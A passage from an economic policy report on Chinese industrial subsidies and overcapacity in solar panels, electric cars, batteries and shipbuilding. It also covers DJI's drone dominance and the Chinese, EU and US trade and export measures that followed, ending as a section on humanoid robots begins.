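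Estimates of the manufacturers' losses vary widely. IEA PVPS (2026), the IEA's solar power research programme, puts them at nearly $5 billion. That figure covers losses since early 2024, according to pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026). An analyst named Masson told PV Tech in 2025 that the ten largest Chinese firms had lost "ten billion", apparently in dollars, in 18 months. The lower figure seems too low for the whole industry, because 22 listed makers of polysilicon, wafers, cells and modules together lost 31.4 billion yuan, or about $4.6 billion, in the first nine months of 2026 alone. Longi, one of the largest, has lost money for 12 quarters in a row, and its debts and other liabilities have risen from 57% of its assets to 67%.

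The losses are concentrated among the firms that make the panels and their materials. Of the 99 listed solar companies in 魏's count, the profitable ones earned a total of 36.1 billion yuan and the others lost 37.1 billion. The biggest earner was Sungrow, which makes inverters, the devices that convert a panel's current for the grid.

### Whether the factories closed

Solar has become a main target of Beijing's campaign against involution. In mid-2025 the industry planned a fund to buy and retire about a third of its polysilicon capacity, and the ministry of industry later picked 41 companies for energy inspections. The company behind the fund opened in December 2025 with 3 billion yuan, about a tenth of what the 22 listed makers lost over the next nine months. In April 2026 the government cancelled a tax rebate on solar exports. In August eight polysilicon producers promised not to sell below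 a shared cost benchmark (Zhang, 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*). Regulators want common accounting rules so that they can prove when a firm breaks such a promise, according to *Beijing moves to rein in solar price war* (China Economic Review, 2026).

So far these measures have idled far more capacity than they have closed. More than 40 smaller firms have gone bankrupt, sold themselves or left the market, and the five largest makers cut their workforces by over 30% in 2024. But the polysilicon industry was expected to run at only about 35% of capacity in October 2026, according to *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元* (陆, 2026). Even at that rate, unsold polysilicon reached 587,000 tonnes by the end of the month, more than six months' supply. *China's Solar Boom Hits A Wall As Industry Losses Mount* (Slav, 2026) reports that JA Solar, a large panel maker,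 admitted in August that the effects of capacity cuts "have not yet fully emerged".

Compulsory standards take effect on 1 January 2027 for the energy used to make polysilicon and wafers and for the efficiency of modules and inverters. Tongwei's managers expect the standards to push out older plants. Loans from the expansion years are also falling due, which may force out the most indebted firms. Most of the largest makers lost less in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. But of the eight leading companies that *透视光伏行业三季报* (殷, 2026) examined, only Aiko made a quarterly profit. Aiko credits a newer kind of panel that sells abroad for 10% to 50% more than ordinary ones.

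### Who gained, and what the tariffs saved

Buyers of panels gained most. In 2025, 39 countries installed at least 1 GW, up from 33 the year before, and cheap imports led to a boom in small installations in Pakistan. Chinese investors, lenders, taxpayers and workers bore much of the cost, as did foreign manufacturers. Norwegian Crystals, which supplied silicon ingots, went bankrupt in 2023. The Swiss firm Meyer Burger closed its main German factory in 2024 and shifted its plans to the United States, where it filed for bankruptcy in 2025.

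The American duties of 2012 and the European minimum prices did not stop the decline of OECD producers. The United States now charges 50% on Chinese solar products, penalises Chinese-linked factories in Southeast Asia and detains shipments it suspects involve forced labour. These measures have largely cut Chinese suppliers off from the American market. American module capacity grew from 14.5 GW in 2023 to more than 50 GW in early 2025, but CSIS attributes this mostly to strong demand and manufacturing subsidies. The new plants still import most of their cells and wafers. Protection is also expensive for buyers, because panels from American, European and Indian makers often cost 50% to 100% more than imports.

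More than 90% of major Chinese solar manufacturers are now losing money, according to the IEA report described in *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026), but China still dominates the market. Chinese firms kept investing through the slump, and a newer cell design, TOPCon, went from 8% of the market to 70% in three years. The IEA's *Recent trends* projects that China will supply over 70% of the world's modules in 2030, down from 80% in 2024, and more than 80% of its wafers and polysilicon. Factories outside China could in theory have met most non-Chinese demand for finished panels in 2024, but not for some of the materials and parts that go into them, according to another IEA study reported by pv magazine Australia (2026).

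The OECD suggests that government support helped Chinese firms endure low prices that drove foreign rivals out. The same prices discourage new competitors, since anyone who builds a polysilicon plant outside China has to compete with producers already selling below cost.

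## What subsidies did to electric cars and batteries

Unlike Chinese cities' payments for installing solar panels, Beijing's rebates on electric car sales were limited to cars made in China. From 2016 to 2019, the cars also had to use batteries from an approved Chinese supplier.

### How the support reached carmakers

The rebate ran from 2010 to 2022. The government paid it to the manufacturer and set the amount by features such as driving range, according to *Foul Play?*, a study for Germany's Kiel Institute by Bickenbach, Dohse and colleagues (2024). In 2022 officials approved 30 billion yuan for almost 3.2 million vehicles, or about €1,300 each. BYD, which makes both cars and batteries, received the most, about €1.6 billion. Tesla came next with about €0.4 billion for cars from its Shanghai factory, so a foreign company could qualify by building in China. Zhang and colleagues (2024), cited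 in *Foul Play?*, found that between 2016 and 2019 each extra 1,000 yuan of rebate on Chinese-made cars cut registrations of comparable imports by about 2%.

These figures, like most Chinese statistics on electric cars, include plug-in hybrids. The Kiel total of €5.3 billion for the whole scheme is far too low because it comes from the government's latest reviews of claims, which list only about 75,000 vehicles for 2010 to 2020.

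Buyers of electric cars were also exempt from the 10% purchase tax. The exemption saved them up to 30,000 yuan per car in 2024 and 2025, and the government halved the exemption for 2026 and 2027. Public bodies also bought electric cars and buses, spending more than 100 billion yuan between 2019 and 2021, according to a CSIS estimate quoted by the Kiel economists. Regulations added to demand by requiring carmakers to make electric cars a growing share of their output and by making it easier for buyers to get number plates for them.

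Some cities bought shares in electric car companies. In 2020 Hefei rescued the start-up NIO by buying part of its core business. CSIS's *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024) reports a 17% stake for 5 billion yuan, while the Kiel study reports 24% for 7 billion. Both pairs of figures imply that the business was worth about 29 billion yuan, so they may describe different stages of one deal. Hefei sold most of its holding in 2022.

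### Estimates of the total

CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimates that China spent $230.9 billion on electric cars between 2009 and 2023. Rebates and the tax exemption make up the vast majority, and the rest went to charging points, research and government purchases of vehicles. Spending averaged about $6.7 billion a year until 2017 and reached $45.3 billion in 2023.

The researchers calculated much of this from published rules. For rebates, they multiplied the official rates by sales, assumed that a quarter of the cars did not qualify, and added 15% for local governments. For the tax exemption, they took 10% of an assumed average price of 250,000 yuan for a passenger car and 1.2 million yuan for a commercial vehicle. This put the exemption at $39.6 billion for 2023, but the tax authority's figure was $17.2 billion. Using the official figure would cut total support in 2023 to $22.9 billion,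 support per vehicle from just under $4,800 to about $2,400, and support as a share of sales from 11.4% to about 6%.

The assumed car price probably explains much of the gap. The tax authority's figure comes to roughly 13,000 yuan per vehicle, which implies an average price closer to 130,000 yuan. CSIS kept its own method because the authority has not published figures for earlier years.

CSIS also left out several kinds of support, including cheap land, electricity and credit, equity stakes such as Hefei's, and subsidies to suppliers. Together these could rival the support it counted. Carmakers borrowed at about 2% in 2022, half the average rate for business loans. CATL, the largest battery maker, reported government subsidies of $76.7 million in 2018 and $809.2 million in 2023. The total for electric cars could therefore be higher or lower than CSIS's estimate.

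Company accounts show that subsidies were distributed unevenly. Bickenbach and colleagues found that direct subsidies to BYD rose from about €0.2 billion in 2020 to €2.1 billion in 2022, or from 1.1% to 3.5% of its revenue. If these do not overlap with the rebates, the two together equaled about 6% of BYD's revenue in 2022. GAC, one of the carmakers that now also build humanoids, received €0.1 billion in direct subsidies that year, or 0.76% of its revenue.

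Support per vehicle has fallen steeply from $13,860 in 2018. Defenders of the policy could say that aid to an infant industry normally declines this way. Scott Kennedy, who wrote the CSIS estimate, gives more weight to the 15 years of accumulated support, which he thinks has made it much harder for foreign carmakers to compete.

### The battery approval rule

In March 2015 the industry ministry set conditions for battery makers and began listing those that met them, according to *Why China Succeeds* (2026). From January 2016 to June 2019 a car needed a battery from a listed firm to qualify for the rebate, and every listed firm was Chinese. The leading Korean and Japanese suppliers, including LG, Samsung and Panasonic, lost access to subsidised buyers in what was already the largest market for electric cars.

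When the rule began, Chinese suppliers had less production experience than their foreign rivals, and cars with their batteries cost more than comparable cars. The share of electric models sold in China with Chinese batteries then rose from below 70% in 2016 to nearly 90% in 2019. Outside China, the share rose from almost nothing to 4% over the same period and reached 11% in 2020. South Korean makers came back after the rule ended, but they could no longer threaten the Chinese firms' position.

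These numbers do not prove that the rule made Chinese batteries cheaper, since the technology was improving everywhere. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes in *Drive Down the Cost*, using sales of electric cars in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020. Battery costs are commercial secrets, so the economists inferred them from car prices:

car price = battery cost + other production costs + battery maker's markup + carmaker's markup

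The study estimated the carmaker's markup from how strongly buyers react to prices, the battery maker's markup from a model of bargaining between the two firms, and the cost of the rest of the car from features such as size and power. Subtracting all three from the car's price left the cost of the battery. The study checked its results against industry reports and trade data.

An efficient firm sells more, so its experience may be a result of low costs as well as a cause. The researchers therefore looked for experience that firms had gained by luck. A battery maker whose customers sold cars in countries with generous rebates built up output faster, whether or not it was efficient. The approval rule had a similar effect on the Chinese firms. If costs fell faster at the firms with this extra output, learning was the likely reason.

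Each doubling of a supplier's cumulative output cut its costs by 9.2%, an estimate revised up from 7.5% in the paper's first version. *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that this learning through production accounted for 42% of the fall in battery costs over the period. Technological progress across the industry accounted for 34%, and the rest came mainly from changes in battery chemistry, input prices and factory size.

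The learning rate, 9.2%, is much lower than a simple curve fitted to battery prices suggests. *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) fits such a curve and gets 22.8%. At that rate, four doublings of output cut the cost by almost two-thirds, compared with about a third at 9.2%. Fitting a simple curve treats every fall in cost while output grew as the result of production experience, including those that came from laboratory discoveries. A government that relied on the higher rate would expect too much from subsidised production.

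Even so, learning greatly increased the effect of the subsidies. In the economists' model, rebates alone would have raised sales in the 13 countries by 27.9%, and learning alone by 95%. Together they raised sales by 204%, because each extra car sold made later batteries cheaper, which raised sales further.

Firms learned mostly from their own production. In the January 2025 version of the paper, a firm learned only about 4% as much from a battery made by a rival as from one it made itself, and that effect may be zero. Smaller producers learned more from others, but the leaders' experience was largely private, so the rule gave BYD and CATL a head start that Korean firms could not copy by watching them.

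The economists estimate that the rule cost Europe, North America, Japan and South Korea $7.64 billion, because production moved from cheaper Japanese and Korean suppliers to Chinese ones. Chinese buyers paid more for their cars, and Chinese carmakers lost at first but gained later. China gained overall only because the rule came early, when battery makers still learned a great deal from each additional battery. If officials had imposed it in 2021–2024, Chinese buyers would have lost more than Chinese suppliers gained.

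The study's data end in 2020, which limits how much they explain about China's present lead. Lithium iron phosphate batteries, a cheaper type that BYD and other Chinese carmakers prefer, grew from 6% of the world market that year to 40% by 2023. Much of the recent cost advantage may therefore come from this chemistry, which the study barely covers.

### Buying market share in ships

Subsidies had worse results in shipbuilding, although China won that market too. In *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) studied the subsidies that followed Beijing's decision to make shipbuilding a strategic industry in the 2006–2010 plan. Because China did not publish the amounts, they used data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014 to estimate how far costs fell once the policy began, partly by comparison with other countries. They treated the unexplained fall as subsidy,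 so any other hidden reason for lower Chinese costs would inflate their estimate.

They put the total at 624 billion yuan, about $91 billion:

| What the subsidy paid for | Billion yuan | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entry of new firms | 431 | Land below the market price |
| Production | 156 | Cheap steel, loans to ship buyers |
| Investment | 37 | Cheap long-term loans |

China's shipbuilding subsidies raised its share of the world market by more than 40%, and 70% of the expansion came at the expense of Japan and South Korea. But for every yuan of subsidy, Chinese shipyards earned only 0.18 yuan in extra profit over their lifetimes. Entry subsidies did the most damage because they drew in small, inefficient yards that later stood idle. Subsidies for production and investment favoured larger yards and brought in 1.53 yuan of extra revenue per yuan, although revenue overstates the benefit because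 it leaves out costs.

After the financial crisis, the government stopped new shipbuilders from entering the industry and directed support to a list of approved yards. Subsidies worked better when they were concentrated on efficient firms, but officials favoured state-owned yards over the most efficient ones. They also spent most heavily during the boom, when expansion cost the most. Unlike battery makers, shipyards showed no sign of learning from one another's output, so a common justification for subsidising a whole sector did not apply.

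The larger fleet also lowered freight rates by about 6% and increased Chinese trade by about 5%, according to a rough calculation. Naval construction grew severalfold at state-owned yards that also built commercial ships. Some of the subsidies may have contributed to that growth, but data on warships are limited.

### What industrial policy costs the whole economy

IMF economists Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimate in *Industrial Policy in China* that support for all the industries China favours costs about 4% of GDP a year. Their figure includes cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land, and draws on company accounts and the land registry. *Two Decades of Chinese Industry Subsidies* (Xiang, Yin and Zi, 2026) gives a lower figure, about 0.8% of GDP since 2008, because it is based on the direct fiscal support that China reports to the World Trade Organization. Neither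 figure is an estimate for electric cars.

The IMF economists then modelled how the support moved workers and capital between firms. Subsidies led favoured firms to produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers held output down elsewhere. The economists estimate that this misallocation lowers China's productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 1.2%. A carmaker can become a world leader while the policy that supported it makes the country slightly poorer. The model does not show which industries repaid their support.

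Some of the waste may have come from cities copying each other's industrial policies. A study by Fang, Li and Lu, described in Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, found that firms in cities that did this had lower revenue, profits and productivity.

### Rival explanations

Subsidies do not fully explain China's success in electric cars, since Europe and the United States also subsidized purchases, sometimes by more per car. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Mazzocco (2023) stressed the timing of Chinese support, which coincided with rapid advances in batteries, while many established carmakers dismissed electric cars until recently. *The Demise of the Global ICE Industry* argues that a change in a product's basic design often lets newcomers displace incumbents, and that an electric motor is much simpler to master than an engine. Chinese companies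 that had trailed in petrol cars for decades no longer had to catch up in them.

Competition and engineering mattered too. According to Kennedy, the leaders in China were independent private firms such as BYD and Geely, not the joint ventures through which foreign carmakers had transferred technology. Xing, Liu and Zhang argue that neither competition nor policy would have been enough alone. Some of the engineering was a response to public money. In *Industrial Policies and Innovation*, Barwick, Kwon and colleagues found that a 10% increase in the financial incentives that carmakers and battery makers received led to about 4% more innovation in electric cars.

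Tesla is often credited with raising Chinese suppliers' standards. Its Shanghai factory buys more than 90% of its components locally, and *Why China Succeeds* says this greatly helped the supply chain. But the factory was also a result of policy. In 2018 China announced that it would lift its limits on foreign ownership of carmakers, starting with electric and special-purpose vehicles. Tesla then collected rebates on the cars it built there.

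The studies differ in which of these causes they can tell apart:

| Study | What it can separate | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Barwick and colleagues on batteries | A firm's production experience from industry-wide technology, factory size and input prices | Why Chinese firms pulled further ahead after 2020 |
| *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* | Demand, learning, new models and subsidies in Chinese sales, 2015–2024 | Whether early subsidies brought about the later learning and new models |
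| Barwick and colleagues on ships | Subsidies for entry, production and investment | Subsidies from other unobserved causes of lower costs |
| Garcia-Macia and colleagues | Types of policy across the economy | The effect on any one industry |

The battery study gives the best evidence on cause and effect. It supports only the claims that subsidies sped up a technology that was already improving and that the approval rule shifted much of the resulting experience to Chinese firms. None of the four studies measures what Tesla contributed or how much competition between Chinese brands would have achieved without public money.

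### The price war

Beijing cut the rebate in 2022 and ended it the next year, partly to reduce the number of carmakers. In mid-2024 China still had about 200 electric carmakers, according to CSIS, with far more capacity than the domestic market could absorb. As stocks of unsold cars grew, the companies fought a price war at home and tried to export more, and very few of them made a profit.

The gap between capacity and demand was even larger in batteries. In 2023 China's cell factories ran at less than 40% of capacity. Its factories could make almost four times the cathode material and nine times the anode material that the world's electric cars needed. This surplus existed even though one company, CATL, held 43% of the Chinese battery market that year.

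Kennedy thinks the endless support results from an inefficient system that helps too many firms for too long, and he doubts that it is a plan to dominate the world market. Better cars and rising sales also persuade owners that they can outlast their rivals, so few sell their companies or merge. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes industrial policy, argues that such policies typically produce far more losers than winners, at great cost, and questions whether they work even in China's most celebrated industry.

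Halving the tax exemption has made the market harder for weaker brands in 2026. The change adds about 7,500 yuan to the cost of a 150,000-yuan car, which a producer with unsold stock may have to absorb.

### Europe's duties and what followed

In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that global markets were "flooded with cheaper Chinese electric cars". The Commission opened an investigation that October. To impose countervailing duties (tariffs that offset a foreign subsidy), it had to show that the subsidies went to specific firms and benefited them, and that they harmed or threatened European carmakers.

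The duties took effect in October 2024 for five years, on top of the EU's ordinary 10% tariff. They vary by company because the companies received different levels of subsidy. ArenaEV's *EU and China shake hands on new deal for EV prices* (2026) lists 7.8% for Tesla's Shanghai cars, 17% for BYD and 35.3% for the state-owned carmaker SAIC. Earlier in 2024, the United States set its tariff at 100%, a rate CSIS thinks was meant to keep Chinese cars out altogether.

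Chinese car exports to the EU kept rising, reaching 1.21 million in the first 11 months of 2025, up 35% on a year earlier (Caixin Global, 2026). Exports of pure electric cars, the only ones subject to the duties, rose 15% to 580,000. By subtraction, exports of all other cars, including hybrids, rose about 60%. The duties probably slowed growth in pure electric car exports and pushed exporters towards hybrids.

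CMS's *Electric vehicles from China*, a law firm's guide to the case, also notes that registrations of Chinese-brand electric cars in Europe fell after the duties began. Exports still rose, which is possible because Western companies also ship cars from Chinese factories. In April 2026, Rhodium Group's *Don't Stop Me Now* found that total imports of Chinese cars were still accelerating. Its analyst doubted that the Commission's next proposal would be enough to protect European carmakers. The proposal would tie public support to European-made content, much as China once tied rebates to Chinese batteries.

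The EU has since offered exporters a way to avoid the duties by committing to a minimum price. In February 2026 the Commission accepted the first such offer, which Volkswagen's Chinese subsidiary had made for one model, together with a limit on the number of cars. The exporter keeps the extra money from the higher price, whereas a duty would go to the EU. In its guidance, the Commission mentions the risk that exporters could get round the minimum by discounting hybrids they also sell.

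In October 2026 the Commission opened a safeguard inquiry into hybrids. Safeguards are measures against a surge of imports from any country, and they require no proof of subsidy. Less than a month later it announced provisional quotas on certain hybrids from 1 December, for up to 200 days, according to EUbusiness' *Commission imposes provisional import quotas on hybrid cars* (2026) and Li (2026) in China's state-run Global Times. Li gives China's quota as 192,000 cars, equivalent to 350,000 a year and the largest of any supplier. Chinese negotiators had agreed favourable terms with the EU beforehand, according to Yicai Global's *EU's Hybrid EV Probe Riles Key Trading Partners* (2026), although China's commerce ministry reserved the right to challenge the measure. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey objected to the inquiry, and the quotas now limit their carmakers' sales as well.

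## How China came to dominate small drones, and how that became leverage

DJI, a private company in Shenzhen, took most of the world market for small drones, the battery-powered aircraft that hobbyists, farmers and police forces fly. By 2015 it had about 70% of the consumer market. It had much less visible help from the state than China's solar panel and electric car industries, in which hundreds of subsidised firms competed.

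### How DJI won

Frank Wang founded DJI in 2006 with two classmates in a tiny rented office, according to the South China Morning Post's *How DJI continues to stay ahead of its rivals*. In 2013 the company released the Phantom, a fully assembled drone that beginners could fly out of the box, when most four-rotor drones were hard for novices to control. DJI claims the Phantom created the consumer drone market, as reported in DroneDJ's *Is DJI subsidized by the Chinese government?* (2025). The claim is self-serving, but the market did grow fast. Two years after the Phantom's release, Dillow (2015), in *Can 3D Robotics put a dent in China's consumer drone dominance?*, put the market at $2 billion.

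Shenzhen gave DJI an advantage that foreign rivals could not easily copy. Robohub's *Why DJI is succeeding in making and selling drones and 3DR didn't* (2016) points out that all of DJI's component suppliers were nearby, so it could change a design quickly. Fulco reported for a Beijing business school that the Californian start-up 3D Robotics planned to move its production from Mexico to Shenzhen. The company later stopped making drones anyway.

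DJI also designed its products to share parts. The professional Mavic 3 Enterprise uses the same battery as the consumer Mavic 3, so a fire department benefits from the volume of hobbyist purchases. A quarter of DJI's 14,000-plus employees work on product development.

Drone prices fell quickly, and in 2017 DJI launched the Spark, a drone the size of a soda can, for less than $500. Fortune (2017) reported that half a dozen companies, including Parrot of France and the American camera maker GoPro, had been competing for the same buyers two years earlier. By the end of 2015 most had begun moving into drone services, and GoPro soon left the business. DJI's sales rose 60% in 2016, to $1.4 billion.

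The drone market has long been concentrated in one Chinese company, DJI. Testimony to a US congressional commission in 2025 put DJI's share at 90% of the world's consumer drone market and nearly 70% of all drones. In September 2026, *US President Donald Trump imposes 100% tariff on drones* (Chivers, 2026) still put its share of the world market above 70%. In the United States, DJI sells more than half of all commercial drones, according to *Is the US banning drones from China* (Razdan, 2026). *The US has banned the world's best drones* (The Next Web, 2026) puts its US share at about 80% when consumer models are included.

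### How much the state helped

DJI has given inconsistent accounts of its state shareholders. In 2022 the Washington Post found that four investment bodies owned or run by the Chinese state had invested in the company (republished in Stars and Stripes, 2022). DJI told KPBS (2022), a Californian broadcaster, that "The Chinese government has not invested in DJI." By 2025 it was saying that several state-owned banks, a state insurer and two municipal funds held less than 6% of its shares and less than 1% of the votes. The earlier denial is true only if money from a state-owned fund does not count as government investment. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), a US congressional committee that investigates China's ruling party, lists the Shanghai Venture Capital Guidance Fund as one of the four investors. Similar guidance funds now buy stakes in robot start-ups.

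The publicly known state stakes in DJI probably did not cause its rise, though they may have helped it keep its lead. The Post described the state investments as made "in recent years", and by 2022 DJI had led the market for at least seven years. The backer that Fortune named in 2017 was Accel, an American venture capital firm.

Cash subsidies are harder to trace, and the best public evidence comes from DJI's lawsuit to get off the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", where it has been since 2022. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, set out the Pentagon's public reasons for the listing. China's planning agency, the NDRC, had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 National Enterprise Technology Centers. A Chinese news article said such centres get tax breaks, money from state funds and cash subsidies of up to 5 to 15 million yuan.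 DJI's lawyers said it had never received anything through this status. The court accepted the Pentagon's inference that it had, but under a standard that defers heavily to the Pentagon.

Even if DJI received the full 15 million yuan, that is only about $2.2 million, or less than 0.2% of its 2016 sales. The article listed other subsidies that DJI had sought and received, but DJI is privately held, so there seems to be no public total to compare with the subsidies BYD received in 2022, which equaled 3.5% of its revenue.

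In August 2026 the appeals court sent back one question because the judges could not rely on the Pentagon's explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defence industry, which was entirely blacked out. The court did not test the other grounds the Pentagon had added in a new list that June, including a government title for leading manufacturers ("Single Champion") and ties to the People's Armed Police.

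American competitors still blame Chinese state support. Guardian Ag, a Massachusetts drone maker quoted in AgFunderNews' *Ag spray drone market disruption looms as deadline approaches*, says state-backed policies flooded the world with cheap drones and drove out competitors. The Next Web instead attributes the price gap to scale, since DJI makes millions of drones a year and its largest American rival makes thousands. Neither breaks down the costs. Public support for Shenzhen's electronics suppliers may have lowered DJI's costs, but it would also have lowered costs for any foreign company buying parts there. On this evidence, DJI owes less to subsidies than the solar and electric car makers do, and a countervailing duty that offset only its known subsidies would hardly change its prices.

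### Chinese controls on drones and parts

China first imposed export controls on drones in 2002. In July 2023 it widened them with two announcements, one on drone-related equipment and a temporary one on drones, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). From 1 September, exporters needed a licence for certain engines, lasers, communication equipment and anti-drone systems. The commerce ministry told CGTN that high-performance drones have military attributes and that controlling them is an international norm.

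The ministry revised the list a year later. The new list includes infrared cameras, lasers for marking targets, long-range imaging radar, radio equipment and inertial sensors, which track a drone's movement without satellite signals (WorldECR, 2024). The ministry also replaced the temporary controls with a ban on exporting any unlisted civilian drone for military or terrorist use (Fortune, 2024). It issued the notice jointly with a department of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces (Global Times, 2024).

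An export control that lists specific parts is fairly predictable, because an exporter can check whether a lens or an engine is on the list. A ban that depends on the buyer's purpose gives officials more discretion. The same drone may be legal to sell to a farmer and illegal to sell to a soldier, and Beijing decides how closely to check each sale.

### Skydio's batteries

Beijing can also cut off a single company without changing its export rules. On 10 October 2024 it imposed sanctions on three American companies, including Skydio, the largest American drone maker, over arms sales to Taiwan. Skydio's chief executive, Bry, wrote in *China's Sanctions on Skydio*, a letter to customers, that the company's only customer in Taiwan was the National Fire Agency.

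Skydio assembled its drones in the United States and had spent years finding suppliers outside China, but it still bought its batteries in China. Its only battery supplier was a Dongguan-based subsidiary of TDK, a Japanese company. Chinese officials ordered the subsidiary to stop supplying Skydio, according to DIGITIMES. The subsidiary's Japanese ownership did not protect Skydio because the factory was in China.

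Skydio had batteries in stock but expected no new source until the spring of 2025, so it rationed customers to one battery per drone. A fire crew that once swapped batteries between flights had to recharge instead. Skydio extended customers' warranties and software licences to make up for the delay.

Skydio survived the sanctions, which Bry called an attempt to eliminate the leading American drone company, and has since announced its largest expansion. But the sanctions did Beijing very little harm, and they also affected Ukraine, which had no part in the dispute. According to the Kyiv Post, Ukraine had ordered thousands of Skydio's X10 drones, which Skydio described as the first American model to pass Ukraine's tests for resistance to electronic jamming.

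### Chinese parts in the war in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have both flown DJI drones in their war, and both build small attack drones in very large numbers from commercial motors, flight controllers, cameras and radios, many of them Chinese. Neither army publishes its suppliers, so the Chinese share is hard to establish, but world production gives a rough idea. According to The Next Web, China makes about 99% of battery cells for consumer and commercial drones and 90% of permanent magnets, so a motor assembled in Kyiv or Moscow probably contains Chinese magnets.

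Each drone motor uses 5 to 15 grams of magnet, so a million drones with four motors each need only 20 to 60 tonnes. In principle, Ukraine could buy that much from Japan, the main alternative to China, at a higher price. Russia would find it harder because Japan has sanctioned it.

China banned drone exports for military use in 2024, while Western governments were criticising its stance on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Strict enforcement would cut off both armies, but lax or uneven enforcement would let Beijing favour one side without changing the rules. The controls also make Ukraine dependent on Chinese officials' decisions, even for parts it buys through civilian traders.

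### How the United States responded

American restrictions began with government buyers. Companies on the US list of Chinese military companies cannot contract with the Departments of Defense or Homeland Security. A 2023 law then barred federal agencies from buying Chinese drones and, from 22 December 2025, others from buying them with federal money. The Pentagon keeps a list of approved models, the Blue UAS (uncrewed aircraft systems) Cleared List. Several states have their own bans.

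The main stated reason is data security. The US commerce secretary found that software in some foreign drones sends the manufacturer data that a foreign government could use, and that operators cannot control this. DJI's head of global policy, Adam Welsh, says users can change their data settings, delete what is stored on the drone or switch off DJI's app. Congress ordered a security review, due by 23 December 2025, that might have settled the matter, but no agency completed it.

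The day before the deadline, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise radio equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States, went further than a ban on DJI. It added all foreign-made drones and their critical components, including flight controllers, communication systems, motors and batteries, to its Covered List, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025). New models cannot get authorisation, but people can still import, buy and fly models that the FCC had already approved. *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley to a similar entry for ground robots, notes that drones on the Pentagon's list are exempt until 2028, as are drones assembled in the United States with at least 65% American components by cost.

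In January 2026 the Commerce Department dropped a separate plan to restrict the computers, flight controllers and software inside Chinese drones, according to DroneXL (2026). Tariffs followed in August under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026) sets these rates:

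| Import | Tariff | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Drones above 25 kg, drones with thermal cameras, docking stations and some critical parts | 100% | 3 September 2026 |
| Other drones of 25 kg or less | 25% | 3 September 2026 |
| Further parts | 25% | 9 February 2027 |

Tariffs are capped at 15% for the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland and Liechtenstein, and at 10% for Britain, provided that almost all the critical parts come from those countries or the United States. The full rate would probably apply to a drone assembled in Germany with Chinese motors. Companies that commit to building American factories can import parts free of these tariffs during construction.

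### What the restrictions have done so far

The clearest numbers come from farming, where customs officers had been blocking DJI shipments on suspicion of forced labour, which DJI denies. American sales of crop-spraying drones fell 59%, from about 8,950 in 2024 to 3,711 in 2025, according to AgFunderNews' *DJI* (2026). But the area farmers treated by drone rose by 59%, so they must have used the drones they had more heavily.

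The American-made share of sales nearly quadrupled, but the market became much smaller. If the share is measured in units, American makers sold at most two-thirds more drones than the year before, which replaced only a small part of the missing DJI drones. Two other Chinese companies, XAG and EAVision, gained the most. Some of the new "American" models are also Chinese designs, such as the EAVision drones that a Missouri dealer plans to build under licence.

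Police and fire departments face the largest price gap. The Next Web reports that American models for professional users cost $10,000 to $30,000, compared with $2,000 to $5,000 for comparable DJI drones. After Florida banned Chinese drones for public agencies, the Broward County sheriff's office grounded 63 DJI drones worth $300,000 and replaced them with only three, according to DroneXL (2025). The town of Port Richey paid $25,000 for each Skydio X10. A state senator claimed that American manufacturers had doubled their prices within months. A price increase would be expected after the ban removed their main competitor.

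Police1's *Leading beyond the DJI drone debate* cites an estimate that 25,000 DJI drones are used in American public safety work. Replacing them all at Port Richey's price of about $25,000 each would cost about $625 million. By comparison, Caixin Global (2026) reported that the Pentagon had announced $1 billion over two years to expand the manufacture of small military drones.

By June 2026, more than 3,000 people had written to the FCC urging it not to restrict the drones they rely on. William Marsiglio, a fire battalion chief in Chesterfield, Virginia, told the agency that DJI drones had brought "countless uses, successes and life-safety wins". Michael Sobolik warns that customers who depend on Chinese robots could lobby in the same way. Some officials are willing to give up the drones. North Dakota is replacing more than 300 DJI drones that watch oil fields, the Canadian border and nuclear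 weapons sites, and the legislator who sponsored the replacement told the Los Angeles Times that more states should do the same.

The first tariffs took effect only in September 2026, and they do little to close the price gap for the cheapest drones. A 25% tariff adds at most $190 to the price of DJI's Mini 4 Pro, which sells for about $760, and the nearest American equivalent costs several times as much. DJI told a court that the Covered List entry alone could cost it $1.5 billion in 2026, though it has a strong incentive to overstate that figure.

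Some sellers have tried to get around the rules. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Widens Drone Crackdown* reports that in July 2026 the FCC moved for the first time to revoke a drone company's authorisations, over false claims of American production, and proposed banning nine companies suspected of reselling foreign drones under other brands. The FCC (2026) also proposed stopping imports of foreign "military-grade" models it had already authorised.

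American manufacturers are investing, but parts remain their weak point. Skydio plans to spend $3.5 billion over five years, with more than $1 billion going to American suppliers and a factory five times the size of its present one. The White House proclamation describes many American drone makers as highly dependent on foreign motors, speed controllers and lithium-ion batteries. American suppliers take six months or longer to deliver motors and batteries that Chinese suppliers ship in weeks. A new battery cell plant takes two to four years to build and a rare-earth processing plant three to five, so the tariff on further parts will take effect well before most of the factories meant to replace those imports are built.

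## State money, demand and overcapacity in Chinese humanoid robots

DJI built its lead in drones with little visible public money. China's humanoid robot makers get much more, but there seems to be no reliable total. Most of the public funds that support them also support other industries, and some of the money goes to robot buyers.

### How public money reaches robot makers

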